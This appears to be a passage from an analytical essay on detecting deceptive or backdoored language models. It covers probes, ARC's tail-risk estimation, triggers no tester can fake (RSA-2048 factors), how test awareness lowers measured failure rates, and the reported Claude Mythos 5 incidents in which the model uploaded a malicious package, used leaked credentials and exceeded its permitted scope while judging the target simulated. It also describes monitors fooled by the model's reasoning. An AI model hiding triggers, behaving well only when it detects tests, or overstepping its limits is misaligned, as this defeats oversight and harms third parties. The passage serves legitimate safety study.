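The detection and removal results are harder to transfer to a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. Most planted triggers are short strings, and the researchers taught the response with many examples. Such a model would have no such examples for the scanner to find. Its trigger might be a judgement based on dozens of details, and its response might differ every time. The scanner did less well even on models trained to write insecure code, where outputs vary more. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all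 of the six models.

Probes may transfer better because they can detect an intention to misbehave instead of a particular string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Researchers trained some of these probes on general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger. But they had also trained the model to have exactly two modes of behavior, so the difference between the modes may be unusually clear. As with any detector of rare failures, false alarms could far outnumber real cases.

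### Would a deceptive model ever slip up?

ARC argues that low probability estimation could expose a deceptive model without finding its trigger. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will presumably sometimes mistake one for real use, and it may then take a harmful action. A benign model has no reason to do so, and ARC doesn't expect models to take catastrophic actions by accident. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher failure rate, even if both rates are tiny.

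Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in 100,000 inputs, and then takes a detectable harmful action one time in 1,000. Its failure rate in tests is one in 100 million (10^-8), so a million tests have only a 1% chance of catching it. If a benign model's rate is 10^-15, an estimate for the deceptive model that is a thousand times too low would still be 10,000 times the benign rate, which is accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

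The input distribution has to include some convincing imitations of real use, but the tester doesn't have to know which ones they are. For the model waiting for 2032, Hilton suggests randomising details that a tester can't predict, such as the president's name. If an article has ten such details and each has a one in 20 chance of passing the model's check, about one article in 10 trillion will pass them all. No search would find one by chance. But if an analysis of the network showed which checks the model makes and what it does when they all pass, an estimator could multiply the probabilities of passing each check.

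As in ARC's other examples, multiplying the checks' probabilities is safe only if the checks are independent. If someone copied one test article in a million from real use, that article would pass all ten checks, and the true rate of mistakes would be at least one in a million instead of one in 10 trillion. The estimator would have to detect that the checks have a common cause.

False alarms could also hide the difference between a benign model and a deceptive one. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the measured rates in the example are 1.00 in a million for the benign model and 1.01 in a million for the deceptive one. Estimates from activations are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, so they could not reveal a 1% difference. ARC acknowledges that its method would fail if false alarms were more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

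### A trigger that no test can imitate

A model could also choose a signal that testers can't fake. One example is the model in the previous section that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. In Paul Christiano's version, it tries to seize power when it sees them. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so testers can't trick it with wrong ones, even though they can convincingly imitate real use.

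The two factors have about 309 digits each. There are more than 10^305 primes of that size, so if a tester put random ones into the inputs, the chance of including a correct factor would be around one in 10^305. Matolcsi argues that even a perfect estimator would give a negligible failure rate, and training to lower it would probably have no effect on the model's plan. Once somebody publishes the factors, the true probability of failure might be close to 1.

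A model that multiplied unreliably might accept some wrong factors, and an estimator could in principle detect this. But a model with a calculator would not have that weakness.

Hilton suggests defining the input distribution indirectly, for example as the inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. For RSA-2048, a tester could specify "inputs that contain two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" without being able to write one. Nobody could draw samples from this distribution, but a method that works from the network's weights might still use it. The tester would still have to guess which puzzle the model had chosen. ARC notes that the model might choose any puzzle it expects someone to solve, or a future event that it can predict but the testers can't.

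ARC replies that an estimator should understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model assigns a 90% probability to somebody publishing the factors while it is in use, the estimate should reflect that probability, even though no tester can produce the factors today.

Matolcsi's objection to ARC's standard of what a model "knows" applies here too. The 90% figure exists only in the model's planning, so the tester faces the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it believes.

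ARC had hoped for the reverse, that tail estimates would help solve the older problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and could fool the sensors that monitor it. The developer may have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. But if the sensors had even a one in a trillion chance of catching such tampering, the developer could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the system to reduce it.

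ARC's approach needs only a sufficiently varied distribution to handle a trigger such as a date. But Matolcsi's objection seems right for a secret cryptographic trigger, because only the model has the most important number. He says ARC acknowledges the problem, but he knows of no proposed solution.

### How recognising tests changes the measured rate

Current models often do recognise tests, whether or not they have hidden aims. Let a be the share of test inputs that a model treats as tests. Let r_test be its failure rate on those inputs, and r_use its failure rate on inputs that it treats as real. Then

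measured rate = a · r_test + (1 − a) · r_use.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of test inputs as tests and never fails on those. If it fails at rate r_use on inputs it takes for real use, the measured failure rate is (1 − a) · r_use. At a = 99.9%, the measured rate is a thousand times lower than the rate in real use, assuming that the model recognises real use correctly and that the two kinds of input are otherwise alike. Importance sampling cannot correct this unless its proposal distribution also changes whether the model treats an input as a test.

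OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in a 2025 study of training against scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed how aware the models were of being tested, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

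Greater awareness of being tested probably did not explain the whole thirtyfold reduction in covert actions. If o3 initially recognised half of the tests and never acted covertly in those, it would have had to recognise about 98.5% of tests after training for awareness alone to explain the reduction. A smaller increase in awareness could still have made the training look several times more effective than it was.

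Anthropic's measurements suggest that test awareness is increasing. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using tools that read the model's activations concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

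If awareness prevented every failure in that 43% and had no effect on the rest, the failure rate without it would be only about 1.75 times the measured one, a small error compared with those of most rare-event estimates. The danger is greater if the model recognises nearly all the tests in which it could do serious harm, because an average over all audits would hide this.

### Models that mistook real targets for a simulation

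Recognising tests can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

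Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing.

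The researchers also edited the evidence at points in the transcript and reran the model from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the attack, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it was still about as likely to act outside its permitted environment. It abandoned the original route only after an unambiguous message that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

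This makes a model's stated belief a poor guide to what it will do. The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was private. The same problem would affect any attempt to get a model's own estimate of when a trigger will appear.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond completing the assigned task, so these incidents are not examples of deceptive alignment as ARC defines it. But they exposed a failure that testing before release had missed. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

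The measured rate of these incidents also depends heavily on which inputs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found those three and one more, seven runs in total, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, so the 82% does not estimate how often this happens in use.

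In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the formula, these failures all fall under r_test, and the test provided almost no information about r_use. The rate could overstate the danger if the models would stop when facing a real target, or understate it if they would again mistake a real target for a simulation.

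Separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute led to a similar dispute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. A lower failure rate in the same kind of test can't settle that disagreement.

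The detector can make the same mistake as the model. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A failure rate based on the monitor's output with the reasoning included would have missed most of the behaviour, however good the sampling method.

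Ordinary training helped once Anthropic knew what to look for. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks that taught appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more of this training. This is encouraging for failures that a simulation can reproduce, but it does not help with failures that no tester has thought to simulate.

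### Evidence that a model is not deceptive

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

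METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that none of the conclusions changed. If confidence rests mainly on limited capability, it will weaken as models improve unless there is better evidence about their behaviour outside tests.
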